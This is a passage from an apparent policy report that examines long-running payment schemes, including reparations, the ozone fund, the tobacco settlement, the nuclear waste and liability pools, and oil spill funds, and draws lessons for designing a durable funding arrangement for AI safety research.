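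The Young Plan lowered the payments but removed most of this protection. It also scheduled payments for almost 59 years, so Germans not yet born would be paying for a war that ended in 1918. Nationalists campaigned against the plan in 1929, which gave Hitler national publicity. After a banking crisis in 1931, President Herbert Hoover proposed that governments suspend war payments for a year. In 1932 the creditors met in Lausanne and agreed to cancel almost all the reparations Germany still owed. The agreement never formally took effect, but Germany didn't resume payment.

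Some of the debt survived because private investors held it. Germany had sold bonds abroad to support both plans, and two-thirds of the money from the 1930 issue went to the creditor governments. Through this form of securitisation, the governments got cash early and the bondholders were left with the risk. Hitler's government defaulted on the bonds too, but the bondholders kept their claims, which became part of the 1953 negotiations.

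### Could Germany have paid?

Historians still disagree about whether Germany was unable or unwilling to pay reparations. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1919 that the Allies' demands were far beyond its means. Germany had to raise taxes in marks, then turn those marks into pounds, francs and dollars by exporting much more than it imported, while its creditors used tariffs to keep German goods out.

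Étienne Mantoux, a French economist, replied to Keynes in a book published after Mantoux's death in 1945 that Germany had soon found far larger sums for rearmament. Keynes himself had estimated that Germany could pay about 40 billion gold marks, not far below the 50 billion the Allies seriously expected. The historian Stephen Schuker later calculated that Germany had received more in foreign loans it never repaid than it had paid in reparations.

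Mantoux's comparison is weaker than it looks, because a government can pay for tanks in its own currency. Schuker's point is stronger, but it also suggests one reason the system broke down. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl argues that the Dawes Plan encouraged reckless lending, because investors expected Germany to pay them before it paid reparations. When the Young Plan changed that, investors became less willing to lend, and Germany lost the money it had been using to pay reparations.

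The two explanations fit different years. In the early 1920s Germany could probably have paid more if its governments had been willing to raise taxes and face voters' anger. By the summer of 1931, after foreign lenders had pulled out, it couldn't have kept paying for long even if it had wanted to. Recipients of a developer's funding would also struggle to tell inability from unwillingness, because a company that says it can't afford a payment may be right or may prefer to spend the money on more chips.

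There was much less of this argument over the 1953 agreement because the payments were smaller. West Germany paid around 570 million Deutschmarks a year at first, or about 3% of its export earnings, whereas the highest yearly payment under the Dawes Plan had been about a fifth of exports. Both sides also had good reasons to make the deal work, since West Germany wanted to regain access to foreign credit and the United States wanted a prosperous ally in the Cold War.

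Under the settlement, creditors agreed to postpone some of the 1945 to 1952 interest on the old bonds until Germany was reunited, which might never have happened. After reunification in 1990, Germany issued new bonds for this interest, and it made the final payment, of about €70 million, on 3 October 2010. With that payment, Germany finished repaying investors who had lent it money in connection with First World War reparations, though newspapers reported it as the end of the reparations themselves.

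### The ozone fund

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol has run since 1991 on funding commitments of no more than three years. It pays the extra costs that developing countries face when they stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developed countries agree on a replenishment every three years, and each pays a share based on the UN scale of assessments.

Before each round, a panel of experts estimates how much money developing countries will need to meet their obligations. Governments then negotiate the total. The first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined, which they did. The budget rose from $540 million for 2021 to 2023 to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, largely because governments had agreed to phase down another group of chemicals, used mainly in cooling, which a schedule drawn up in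 1991 could hardly have allowed for.

Developed countries have paid well over 90% of what they agreed to give. Russia and other former communist countries owe much of the older debt. The fund treated them as developed even though their economies collapsed in the 1990s. The United States has sometimes paid late because Congress approves the money one year at a time. Its share is about 22%, so a single missed year could leave a large shortfall.

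The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members don't fully explain these payments, because a member that falls behind with its contributions remains a member, and no authority collects what it owes.

The recipients have some power, however. The treaty recognises that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on the promised financial help. If the money is inadequate, a developing country can notify the other members that it can't comply, and they can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter. Donors that underpay therefore risk losing the reductions in dangerous chemicals that they wanted.

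Safety researchers usually have no such leverage, because a developer can stop their grants and keep selling its models. A government could give them some by making a benefit to the developer depend on the payment. For example, independent evaluators might issue the certificate a developer needs for public contracts only after the developer has paid its share of their costs.

The ozone fund also had an easier job than an AI safety fund would have. Experts could estimate the cost of replacing a factory's equipment and later check whether the factory still used the old chemicals. Without estimates like these, each funding round for AI safety could turn into a dispute about how much research is enough.

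### Long schedules and short rounds

A long fixed schedule gives recipients the most certainty, but the four histories don't suggest that length alone makes a promise strong. The Young Plan was the longest and collapsed almost immediately. Britain repaid its 50-year loan, with modest instalments, a growing economy and a limited right to postpone. IFFIm's longest grants have gone well so far, but no donor has faced a crisis like Germany's in 1931 while owing it money.

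Short rounds make it easier to correct mistakes. The ozone fund could raise its budget when its task grew, and a fund paid for by AI developers could adjust its budget as their revenues changed. But each round gives every payer a chance to leave without breaking a promise. Short rounds also expose a fund to delays, as when the pandemic held up final agreement on the ozone fund's 2021 to 2023 budget until July 2022, halfway through the period.

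A fund could combine the two by overlapping its commitments. Suppose developers sign binding six-year grants and renew them every three years. A developer that declined to renew would still owe three years of payments, so recipients would always know at least their next three years of income. This would also reduce the last-year problem from game theory, since developers would normally renew with three years left. A developer could still decide to leave, but researchers would have time to look for other money.

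A clause that allows postponement needs similar care. It might let a developer postpone two payments in ten years if an auditor confirms a severe fall in its cash and the developer pays a market rate of interest. Without such a clause, a company in real trouble may default and then find it easier not to resume payments. If the clause is too generous, the company will use it whenever it would rather spend the money on something else.

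All this advice comes from a skewed set of cases, because schemes that survive are better documented. IFFIm still publishes annual accounts, but it was only the pilot for a much larger International Finance Facility, which the British Treasury proposed in 2003 to raise up to $50 billion a year in extra aid and which never started. Many smaller funds have closed after one or two rounds, and no historian has written about them. Germany's reparations are a famous failure because the consequences were so terrible, whereas a research fund that ran out of money in its fourth year might leave only a defunct website. The true failure rate of long payment schemes is therefore probably higher than the well-known examples suggest, and some of the terms that seem to have saved the survivors may have been just as common among the schemes that failed.

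## Industry payments under settlements, levies and access agreements

Companies have also kept up payments for decades, usually in return for something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. US cigarette makers wanted an end to the states' lawsuits, nuclear power companies needed operating licences, and vaccine makers needed influenza viruses. The cigarette makers and nuclear power companies paid, but most of their money did little for its stated purpose.

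### The tobacco settlement's formula

In November 1998, 46 US states settled their lawsuits against the four largest cigarette makers over the cost of treating smokers. The Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) calls it the largest civil litigation settlement in US history. The states gave up past and future claims for these costs, though individual smokers could still sue. In exchange, the manufacturers agreed to pay the states every year, forever. They have since paid well over $100 billion.

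The companies could afford this because they passed the cost on to their customers. The leading manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement. Each company's share of the bill depends on its current share of cigarette sales, so the payments work much like a sales tax.

The agreement sets a base amount for each year, which rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018. Jones (2021), in *MSA Tobacco Payments and the Non-Participating Manufacturer (NPM) Settlement*, a presentation for Kentucky's budget forecasters, lists three adjustments to it:

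- **Inflation:** The payment grows every year by 3% or by the rise in consumer prices, whichever is greater.
- **Sales volume:** For every 1% by which the original companies' cigarette sales fall below their 1997 level, the payment falls by 0.98%. The companies give back part of this reduction if their profits have grown enough.
- **Market share:** The payment can also fall if manufacturers outside the agreement take market share from those inside it. The first two percentage points don't count, and each further point cuts the payment by 3%, with a different rate for very large losses.

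Suppose the base amount is $1 billion and has grown by 3% a year for ten years. The companies sell 30% fewer cigarettes than in 1997, and their market share has fallen by eight percentage points. Leaving out the profit adjustment, the payment works out as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Payment due |
|---|---|---|
| Base amount | – | $1,000 million |
| Inflation | 1,000 × 1.03¹⁰ | $1,344 million |
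| Sales volume | Cut of 0.98 × 30% = 29.4% | $949 million |
| Market share | Cut of 3 × (8 − 2) = 18% | $778 million |

The inflation adjustment benefited the states. At 3% a year, a payment grows by 81% over 20 years, while US consumer prices rose by about 50% between 2000 and 2020. But smoking declined so quickly that the volume adjustment cancelled much of the gain. Kentucky's forecasters expected $114.9 million in the 2022 financial year and $102.2 million two years later. They had raised their 2022 forecast by about $5 million in two months, so even a payment with a published formula can be hard to budget for.

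Tying the payments to sales also gave the states an interest in the companies' success. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion to smokers of "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company said the bond might prevent it from making its next settlement payment. More than 30 state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, supported its request for a smaller bond. Safety researchers who receive a share of a developer's revenue could face the same conflict if their findings gave the developer reason to delay a profitable model.

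Under the agreement, a participating manufacturer can't sell a cigarette brand to a company outside the agreement unless the buyer takes on the payments. Florida, which had settled separately in 1997, had to go to court after R.J. Reynolds sold several brands in 2015 and stopped paying the state for them. The court made Reynolds keep paying. The payer clause in the Northlake example similarly covers the sale of an AI developer's models.

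### Ten years of argument about one payment

The market share adjustment caused most of the trouble. It was supposed to protect the participating companies from rivals that could charge less because they paid the states nothing. The states could avoid the reduction in their payments by removing that advantage with a law that required each outside manufacturer to join the agreement or put money into escrow, an account held by a third party.

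The manufacturer must deposit about as much as it would have paid as a member. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, this money can only pay for a judgment or settlement against that manufacturer, which gets back whatever is left after 25 years. The deposit therefore raises an outsider's costs immediately, even if the state never wins a case against that outsider.

The first version of the law had a loophole. A manufacturer outside the settlement could reclaim whatever it had deposited beyond the state's share of what it would have paid nationwide under the settlement. A manufacturer that sold all its cigarettes in a state with a 2% share could get back 98% of its deposit. Manufacturers therefore concentrated their sales in a few states, and legislatures took several years to close the loophole.

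A state that passes the escrow law and "diligently" enforces it is exempt from the market share adjustment, and its part of the reduction falls on the states that don't. In the worked example, the adjustment is $171 million. Suppose ten states each expect $94.9 million before the adjustment. If all ten enforce the law, the manufacturers get no reduction. If two don't, they split the $171 million reduction and receive only about $9.5 million each. If only one doesn't, it loses its whole payment and the manufacturers can't recover the other $76 million.

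This gave states a strong reason to pass the law. At a January 1999 hearing, North Dakota lawmakers heard that the state would always receive 35% of its payment if it passed the law, but could otherwise get nothing (North Dakota Legislature, 1999).

It was much harder to decide whether a state had enforced the law diligently, since the agreement didn't define diligent enforcement. The manufacturers claimed a reduction of about $1.1 billion for cigarettes sold in 2003. Most states denied that they owed anything, and courts across the country sent the dispute to arbitration. Three retired federal judges then examined what each contested state had done, including how much escrow money it had collected, how often it had sued and how many staff it had assigned to enforcement.

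The panel decided the cases of 15 states in September 2013, a decade after the disputed sales. It found that nine had enforced their laws diligently and that Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Pennsylvania had not. Courts in Pennsylvania and Maryland later disagreed with how the arbitrators had treated states that had already settled, and reduced what those two states lost. The next arbitration, about sales in 2004, was still going on in 2020.

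While a dispute was pending, manufacturers could withhold the disputed money or pay it into a special account. CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes* reports an agreement that released $4 billion to 19 states and gave the manufacturers credits against later payments. When New York settled, it received $550 million that had been held in escrow during the decade-long dispute, according to CSP Daily News' *New York, Tobacco Cos. Settle MSA Disputes*. A further agreement, the *2018-2022 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement* (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2020), replaced the disputed adjustments for those years with "Transition Year" credits for the states that signed.

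Both sides may have done better by settling than by spending another decade litigating over the next few years of sales. Their experience suggests that a payment should depend on numbers an auditor can look up. The inflation and volume adjustments involve far more money than the market share dispute, yet they have caused much less litigation. A developer might reasonably want to pay less if rivals outside a safety fund take its customers. The fund could agree to this, but the reduction should depend on audited revenue, not on whether a government had tried hard enough to make the rivals join.

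### Where the tobacco money went

The *Master Settlement Agreement*, as reproduced by the R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company (2024), says in its introductory recitals that the settlement will provide "significant funding for the advancement of public health", but no clause requires the states to spend their payments on health.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2007 that the states had received $52.6 billion from the tobacco settlement between 2000 and 2005, including about $16 billion from bonds sold against future payments. The states allocated about 30% to health care and 23% to budget shortfalls, but only 3.5% to tobacco control. NPR reported in 2013 that Niagara County in New York had spent $700,000 of its share on sprinklers for a public golf course, and that North Carolina had given $42 million to tobacco farmers.

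The share for prevention hasn't grown much since then. Public health groups estimated that states would collect $25.9 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes in the 2024 financial year and spend $728.6 million, or 2.8%, on preventing smoking and helping people quit. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends spending more than four times as much.

The states can defend spending the money on schools or roads. They had sued to recover what they had already spent on treating smokers, so a legislature could treat the payments as a refund. This is a fair reading of the lawsuits, but it is hard to reconcile with the public health language in the agreement the states signed.

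The manufacturers had no reason to object. The settlement had released them from the lawsuits, and they owed the same amount however the states spent it. A successful prevention campaign would also have lost them customers. Smokers and health charities wanted more prevention, but they weren't parties to the agreement. If a developer settled a government's claims by promising money for "AI safety", researchers could be in the same position. Naming them in the agreement and giving them the right to enforce its purpose clause would help.

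Some of the tobacco money reached its purpose because the agreement sent it to a specific recipient. The Missouri Foundation for Health's *Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Factsheet* (2016) notes that the manufacturers paid about $1.5 billion towards public education about smoking, most of which went to a new national foundation that ran anti-smoking campaigns for young people. But after 2003, the agreement required the main education payments only if participating companies held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Their share was already well below that, so the payments stopped.

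Few other states protected their share as strongly as Oklahoma. In 2000 its voters amended the state constitution to put a growing part of the payments into an endowment, from which trustees can spend only the earnings. Legislators can't take the principal without going back to the voters.

### The Nuclear Waste Fund

The US government has failed to deliver what nuclear power companies paid for, even though it has not diverted the fund that holds their money to other uses. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the companies paid into this fund a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its owner would have owed about $7.9 million a year. In return, the Department of Energy promised to start collecting spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

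The companies paid the fee and passed the cost on to their customers. They had little choice, because the law barred regulators from issuing or renewing a reactor's licence unless its owner had signed a disposal contract. By the early 2010s the fee was raising about $750 million a year.

The department never collected the fuel, because it had nowhere to store it. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, but the state fought the plan and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. The Department of Energy (2025) reports that most commercial spent fuel remains at reactor sites, a quarter of which no longer have an operating reactor.

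The power companies sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves. Courts held that the government had to pay damages even though it had no repository, and that it couldn't take the money from the Nuclear Waste Fund. By late 2024 taxpayers had paid about $11 billion, and the department expected to owe tens of billions more. The contracts entitled the companies to compensation, which a pledge would not have done, but no court could make the government build a repository.

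The companies and state regulators also challenged the fee. The law required the department to check each year whether the fee matched the cost of disposal, but without a site the department couldn't say what that cost would be. In 2013 it presented estimates that ranged from a shortfall of about $2 trillion to a surplus of nearly $5 trillion. A federal appeals court called the range too large to be useful and ordered the department to propose a fee of zero, which took effect in May 2014.

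The fund has grown anyway, because it earns interest on government bonds. It held nearly $38 billion in 2018, according to RadWaste Monitor's *DOE Pledges Annual Summary of Nuclear Waste Fund Finances* (2018). The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Summary* gives a balance of about $51.4 billion, up $1.9 billion in a year. The department drew only $11.7 million from the fund that year, for administration and an independent review board.

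Good accounting can't ensure that money collected for a purpose is spent on it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025) shows that the accounting firm KPMG audits the fund, so outsiders can find out how much money it has. But the department can't spend any of it without Congress's approval. Under the federal budget rules, the fees reduced the reported deficit as they came in, while spending on a repository had to compete with other programmes for a limited annual budget. Congress therefore had a reason to keep collecting the fees and put off spending them.

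A government levy for AI safety could end up the same way if the money went into the national budget and legislators had to release it each year. Paying it into an independent trust would avoid that problem. The law could also name a second recipient to receive the money if the first had delivered nothing by a set date, so that developers would still have to pay but researchers wouldn't have to wait decades.

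### Paying for influenza viruses

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories that track influenza and supply manufacturers with the viruses they need to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu because it feared companies would use them to make vaccines its people couldn't afford. After four years of negotiations, governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share viruses and manufacturers share some of the benefits.

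One of those benefits is an annual payment by makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that use the network. Together, these manufacturers are supposed to cover half the network's running costs. WHO estimated those costs at about $56.5 million for 2010, which put the manufacturers' half at about $28 million. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* still gives that as the annual figure. Because the amount isn't adjusted for inflation, it had lost about a third of its purchasing power by 2025 and may no longer cover half the running costs.

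The Framework deferred the decision on how to divide this sum among companies. WHO was short of money and wanted payments to begin by the end of 2012, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012). When talks on the division ran past that date, the manufacturers started paying anyway, based on their market shares. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Plan For Pandemic Flu Proceeds With Questions* (2013) reports that Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, said industry had offered to pay first and work out the method later. Companies paid roughly $18 million for 2012 and have generally come much closer to the full $28 million since.

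To work out who should pay, WHO now sends a questionnaire every year to existing contributors, organisations that do influenza research and everyone recorded as having received pandemic viruses through the network. The amounts take account of each manufacturer's "nature and capacities". Because the total is fixed, a company that understates its business increases its competitors' share, so companies have some reason to watch one another.

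Disputes continued after the payments began, and by 2017 WHO had complained that some companies were paying late. Health Policy Watch reported that governments at that year's World Health Assembly couldn't agree on a paragraph noting the need for timely and adequate payments.

Companies could also benefit without receiving a virus, because a laboratory in the network could pass information about it to a manufacturer that had signed no benefit-sharing agreement. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* reports that governments agreed to close this loophole, which they did in 2019. As companies become able to do more with a genetic sequence alone, the network's control over physical samples gives it less leverage.

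### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund has had this problem from the start. Countries created it in November 2024 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, to collect money from companies that profit from genetic data about plants, animals and microbes. Anyone can download much of this data for free from public databases.

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), large companies that use the data "should" contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, as an "indicative rate". The decision counts a company as large if it exceeds two of these three figures: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The sectors it lists include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services related to genetic data.

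A company that can choose between these rates pays less under the revenue option if its profits exceed 10% of its revenue, and less under the profit option otherwise. A company that makes a loss can choose the profit option and pay nothing. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against $1bn target* (2026) reports an estimate that the 15 largest drug companies, which together made about $161 billion in profit in 2025, would have owed $756 million. That is less than 0.5% of their profits, because companies this profitable pay less under the revenue option.

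The fund was supposed to raise about $1 billion a year. Its receipts have been tiny:

| Date | Total received | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $1,000 | 1 |
| October 2026 | $7,085 | 3 |
| 10 November 2026 | $10,588 | 5 |

The MPTF Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) gives the first figure and also records $7 of interest and a $10 administration fee. The October figure comes from The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* and the November one from Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). All five contributors are small companies. By October they had paid or pledged $10,656, and they have paid almost exactly what they promised. No major drug, agricultural or biotechnology company has paid.

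The fund's contributions are supposed to finance its operations, but they are also too small to pay for the staff who might raise more. The Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) says that a permanent secretariat didn't start work in 2025 for lack of resources, so staff borrowed from the convention's secretariat filled in. A new AI safety fund would do well to secure its running costs before it asks for contributions.

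Companies give several reasons for not contributing. The suggested rate applies to a company's total revenue or profit, not just the part that depends on genetic data, as Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* explains. Some countries have their own benefit-sharing rules, so a company might have to pay twice. Contributors get a certificate for meeting the fund's expectations for the year, but national authorities may not accept it. The drug industry's international federation also argues that not every medicine relies on this kind of data.

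Governments reaffirmed the suggested rates at their October 2026 summit in Armenia but left other rules for their next meeting in 2028, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*.

### Why manufacturers paid one fund and not the other

The most obvious explanation for the difference is that influenza manufacturers need something WHO controls, while companies that use genetic data can get it without paying, but the funds also differ in age, size and how well companies know them. Astrid Schomaker, who heads the biodiversity convention's secretariat, says in El Espectador's *COP17* that the Cali Fund is new and that companies need time to become familiar with it and trust that it can work.

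The two funds can be compared at about the same age:

| | Influenza contribution | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopted it | May 2011 | November 2024 |
| Received in roughly the first two years | About $18 million | $10,588 |
| Rules settled by then | No | No |
| Annual target | $28 million | About $1 billion |
| Companies asked to pay | A few dozen | Up to 21,690 |
| What the payer gets | Viruses and data from WHO's network | A certificate |

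The Cali Fund's age can't explain much of the gap, because influenza manufacturers were already paying millions when their fund was equally young. Unfinished rules can't explain it on their own either, since the manufacturers started paying before anyone had agreed on a method. In January 2013 the drug industry's federation, IFPMA (2013), praised its members' "proactive payments" to WHO. In 2026 the same federation cited unresolved questions about the Cali Fund's design to explain why companies had paid so little.

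Familiarity with the influenza network is a better alternative explanation. The network dates from 1952, and vaccine makers rely on it every year to choose strains for seasonal vaccines, so they knew what they were paying for. But they knew the network well because they depended on it, which makes the effect of familiarity hard to separate from that of access.

The size of the payments probably also affects whether companies contribute. The Cali Fund would ask the 15 largest drug companies for $756 million in total, an average of about $50 million each, while 40 influenza manufacturers splitting $28 million evenly would pay $700,000 each. The Cali Fund also asks thousands of companies to pay, which makes free-riding more tempting. Juliette Landry of the research institute IDDRI told The Straits Times that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. A large company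 could send a token sum, but it might worry that this would look like admitting it owed the rest.

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture came into force in 2004. Companies that take seeds from its shared collections sign a contract that can require them to pay a share of their sales. Yet the first sizeable payment from a seed company under that contract came only in 2018, when a Dutch vegetable breeder paid about $119,000. Companies had had years to become familiar with the treaty, and access did come with a condition, but breeders could often use their own collections instead, and many products didn't trigger a compulsory payment.

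Access is therefore probably the main reason for the difference, but only when companies can't easily find a substitute. It may also work less directly than a threat to cut off supplies. The Framework's section on contributions sets no penalty for non-payment, and some companies have paid late. But WHO has records of who received pandemic viruses and deals with many of the same manufacturers every year, so a company that doesn't pay is easy to identify. The genetic databases, by contrast, record about 34 million downloads a year, many of them anonymous, according to Asianet Newsable.

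A country could test this explanation by requiring a Cali Fund certificate before it approved a new drug. If companies that sold there started paying while similar companies elsewhere didn't, the requirement would probably be the cause, since the fund's age and rates would be the same for both groups. Governments have been invited to adopt measures like this, but Pakhi Das of Plant-for-the-Planet, an environmental charity, told The Straits Times that none had done so and that she knew of no such legislation being discussed.

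A fund that publishes its AI safety research would, like the genetic databases, have little to withhold from developers that don't pay. Payment would have to be a condition of something else developers need, just as the US government made a waste disposal contract a condition of a reactor licence.

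## Liability pools in nuclear power and oil, and proposals for AI

A US reactor licence requires its owner to help pay for accidents at other companies' reactors, an arrangement known as a liability pool. Tanker owners, oil importers and offshore drillers have pools too, and several researchers want frontier AI developers to form one. Pools are a hard test of whether companies keep long-term commitments, because members may pay very little for decades and then owe a large sum for someone else's mistake.

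### How the Price-Anderson Act pays a claim

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays the public after a US nuclear accident and limits the total. The site's own insurance pays first. If the damages exceed that coverage, the owner of every reactor owes a shared pool a retrospective premium, a payment due only after an accident. If that money also runs out, Congress must consider further relief, but it has not promised any.

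The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, gives the amounts as of July 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, however many reactors it has. The retrospective premium is at most about $158 million per reactor, which adds about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the pool. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, each owner can owe another 5% of the premium, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The table applies these amounts to two invented accidents.

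| Source of the money | $3 billion accident | $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $500 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | $2,500 million | $15,010 million |
| 5% surcharge | – | $750 million |
| Left for Congress to consider | – | $3,740 million |
| Bill per reactor | $26.3 million | $165.9 million |

A company with ten reactors would owe $263 million for the smaller accident, even if all its own reactors were running safely. The law limits premiums to about $25 million per reactor per year, so the company would need two years to pay that bill and between six and seven years to pay the full $158 million per reactor.

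The first layer of insurance is cheap, costing a site with one reactor about $1.1 million on average in 2025. All of that goes to American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that share the risk. The insurers had $140 million available when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families within days, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

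No US accident has gone beyond the first layer, so reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium. They still have to show the NRC every year that they could pay one year's instalment. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf and recover the money from the owner.

Congress has renewed the Act repeatedly, and over time it has moved the cost from the government to the operators:

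| Law passed | New expiry | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1967 | $60 million of private insurance, then $500 million from the government |
| 1965 | 1977 | Extended the scheme |
| 1975 | 1987 | Premiums of up to $5 million per reactor began to replace government money |
| 1988 | 2002 | Raised the maximum premium to $63 million |
| 2003 | End of 2003 | Short extension |
| 2005 | End of 2025 | Maximum premium of $95.8 million |
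| 2024 | End of 2065 | Extended the scheme for 40 years |

The Act has lapsed more than once, including between August 1987 and August 1988. But the expiry date applies only to new reactors, so existing members stayed in the pool while Congress debated renewal. An AI safety fund could copy this by letting its rules expire for new members without releasing existing ones.

The NRC also adjusts the premium for inflation at least every five years. i-law's *Increase in liability premiums for US nuclear plants* records an earlier rise, from $83.9 million to $95.8 million. Without these adjustments, inflation would have eroded much of the second layer's value while it went unused.

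European countries add a layer that governments pay jointly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the minimum amounts under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability and its supplements as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

### Whether the cap makes operators careless

The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost Japan more than ¥20 trillion, or well over $100 billion, while the Price-Anderson pool covers about $16 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because victims or taxpayers would bear any damage above it, and operators pay no premium for that risk. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The estimate is low because experts expect such accidents to be extremely rare, and it would be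 much higher if they have underestimated the risk.

The cap could also make reactor owners less careful. In the second layer, the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner, so an owner with one of the 95 reactors would bear about 1% of the cost that its own mistake added to that layer. It would still lose the reactor, which may be worth far more than the premium.

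Trout (2024) replies in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that liability always has a limit in practice, because a bankrupt company can't pay. If lawmakers set the cap well above what an operator owns and require it to buy insurance up to the cap, victims can recover more than they could from an uninsured company with unlimited liability. This is a good answer on compensation, but it does less to explain why an insured operator would be careful.

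For that, Trout points to inspections by insurers and other operators. The operators own and buy insurance from a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Its members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. In one case, when a utility didn't act on INPO's warnings, INPO sent them to the utility's board and to the NRC, which led to the removal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

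Nuclear operators do police one another, but the liability pool probably explains little of this. Operators had faced retrospective premiums since 1975, yet they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, when the most they could owe for a rival's accident was $5 million per reactor. They had much more to lose from new regulations or public pressure to close their plants. NEIL also insures its members' own property, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. The nuclear record therefore better supports the idea that companies police one another when one accident could ruin them all than the idea that they do it to avoid a shared bill.

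### From voluntary oil schemes to a treaty

Oil companies started with a voluntary pool. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude, governments began to negotiate treaties on who should pay. Without waiting for the treaties, tanker owners set up TOVALOP in 1969, an agreement under which each owner accepted responsibility for oil its ships spilled, up to a limit. Two years later oil companies added CRISTAL, which topped up the compensation when TOVALOP's limit was too low.

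These schemes worked unusually well for voluntary schemes, and the owners of most of the world's tankers joined TOVALOP. Oil companies commonly made membership a condition of hiring a ship, so owners who stayed out would lose business. The industry also wanted to prevent harsher national laws.

Both schemes ended on 20 February 1997. The industry had always meant them as a stopgap until enough countries joined the treaties, and stronger versions of those treaties had come into force in May 1996. Extending the voluntary schemes might have given the remaining governments less reason to join.

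Under the treaties, the tanker owner's insurance pays first, up to about $119 million for the largest ships at the exchange rate of April 2025. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), a group of intergovernmental bodies, then pay the remaining claims. The 1992 Fund raises the total available to about $270 million, and a Supplementary Fund raises it to about $1 billion in the countries that have joined. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* lists 122 member states for the 1992 Fund and 33 for the Supplementary Fund. The United States belongs to neither and has its own fund.

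Claimants under the treaty can sue only the ship's registered owner, so they don't have to work out whether the crew, the manager or the company that hired the ship was at fault. The owner loses its liability limit if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result, according to an explanatory note by the IOPC Funds (2025).

Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute to the Funds in proportion to its tonnage. If contributors received 1.5 billion tonnes in total and the 1992 Fund needed £30 million, they would pay 2p per tonne, and a refinery that received ten million tonnes would owe £200,000.

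The Funds raise most of this money after a spill. The *Princess Empress* sank off the Philippines in 2023. According to a paper by the IOPC Funds (2025), 34,063 compensation claims had been paid, and contributors owed another £5 million by 1 March 2026. The total levy agreed in November 2025 was £34.5 million, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. Unlike the nuclear premium, this retrospective charge is one that companies actually pay, year after year, for accidents they didn't cause.

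### Missing tonnage reports

The Funds can't send an accurate bill until a government reports how much oil each company received. As of the November 2025 meeting, 31 reporting entities, mostly member states, still owed reports. When a country doesn't report, companies in other countries have to cover its share.

The 1992 Fund can penalise a state that has two or more reports outstanding or has contributors at least two years in arrears. After a spill, the Fund assesses claims from that state's authorities but withholds payment until the state fixes the problem. Fishermen and hotel owners are still paid. According to a paper by the IOPC Funds (2025), such a state also can't sit on the Fund's executive committee or nominate anyone to its audit body, and the Fund sent formal letters to the states concerned in September 2025.

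These are weak penalties for a country that doesn't expect a spill and has little interest in committee seats. A newer measure is probably more useful. The Funds' director can now bill companies based on estimates when no report has arrived, even for past years, according to Comité Maritime International's *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies*. A fund that charged AI developers a share of revenue could also bill on an estimate when a developer withheld its accounts. Setting the estimate slightly high would give the developer a reason to send the real figures.

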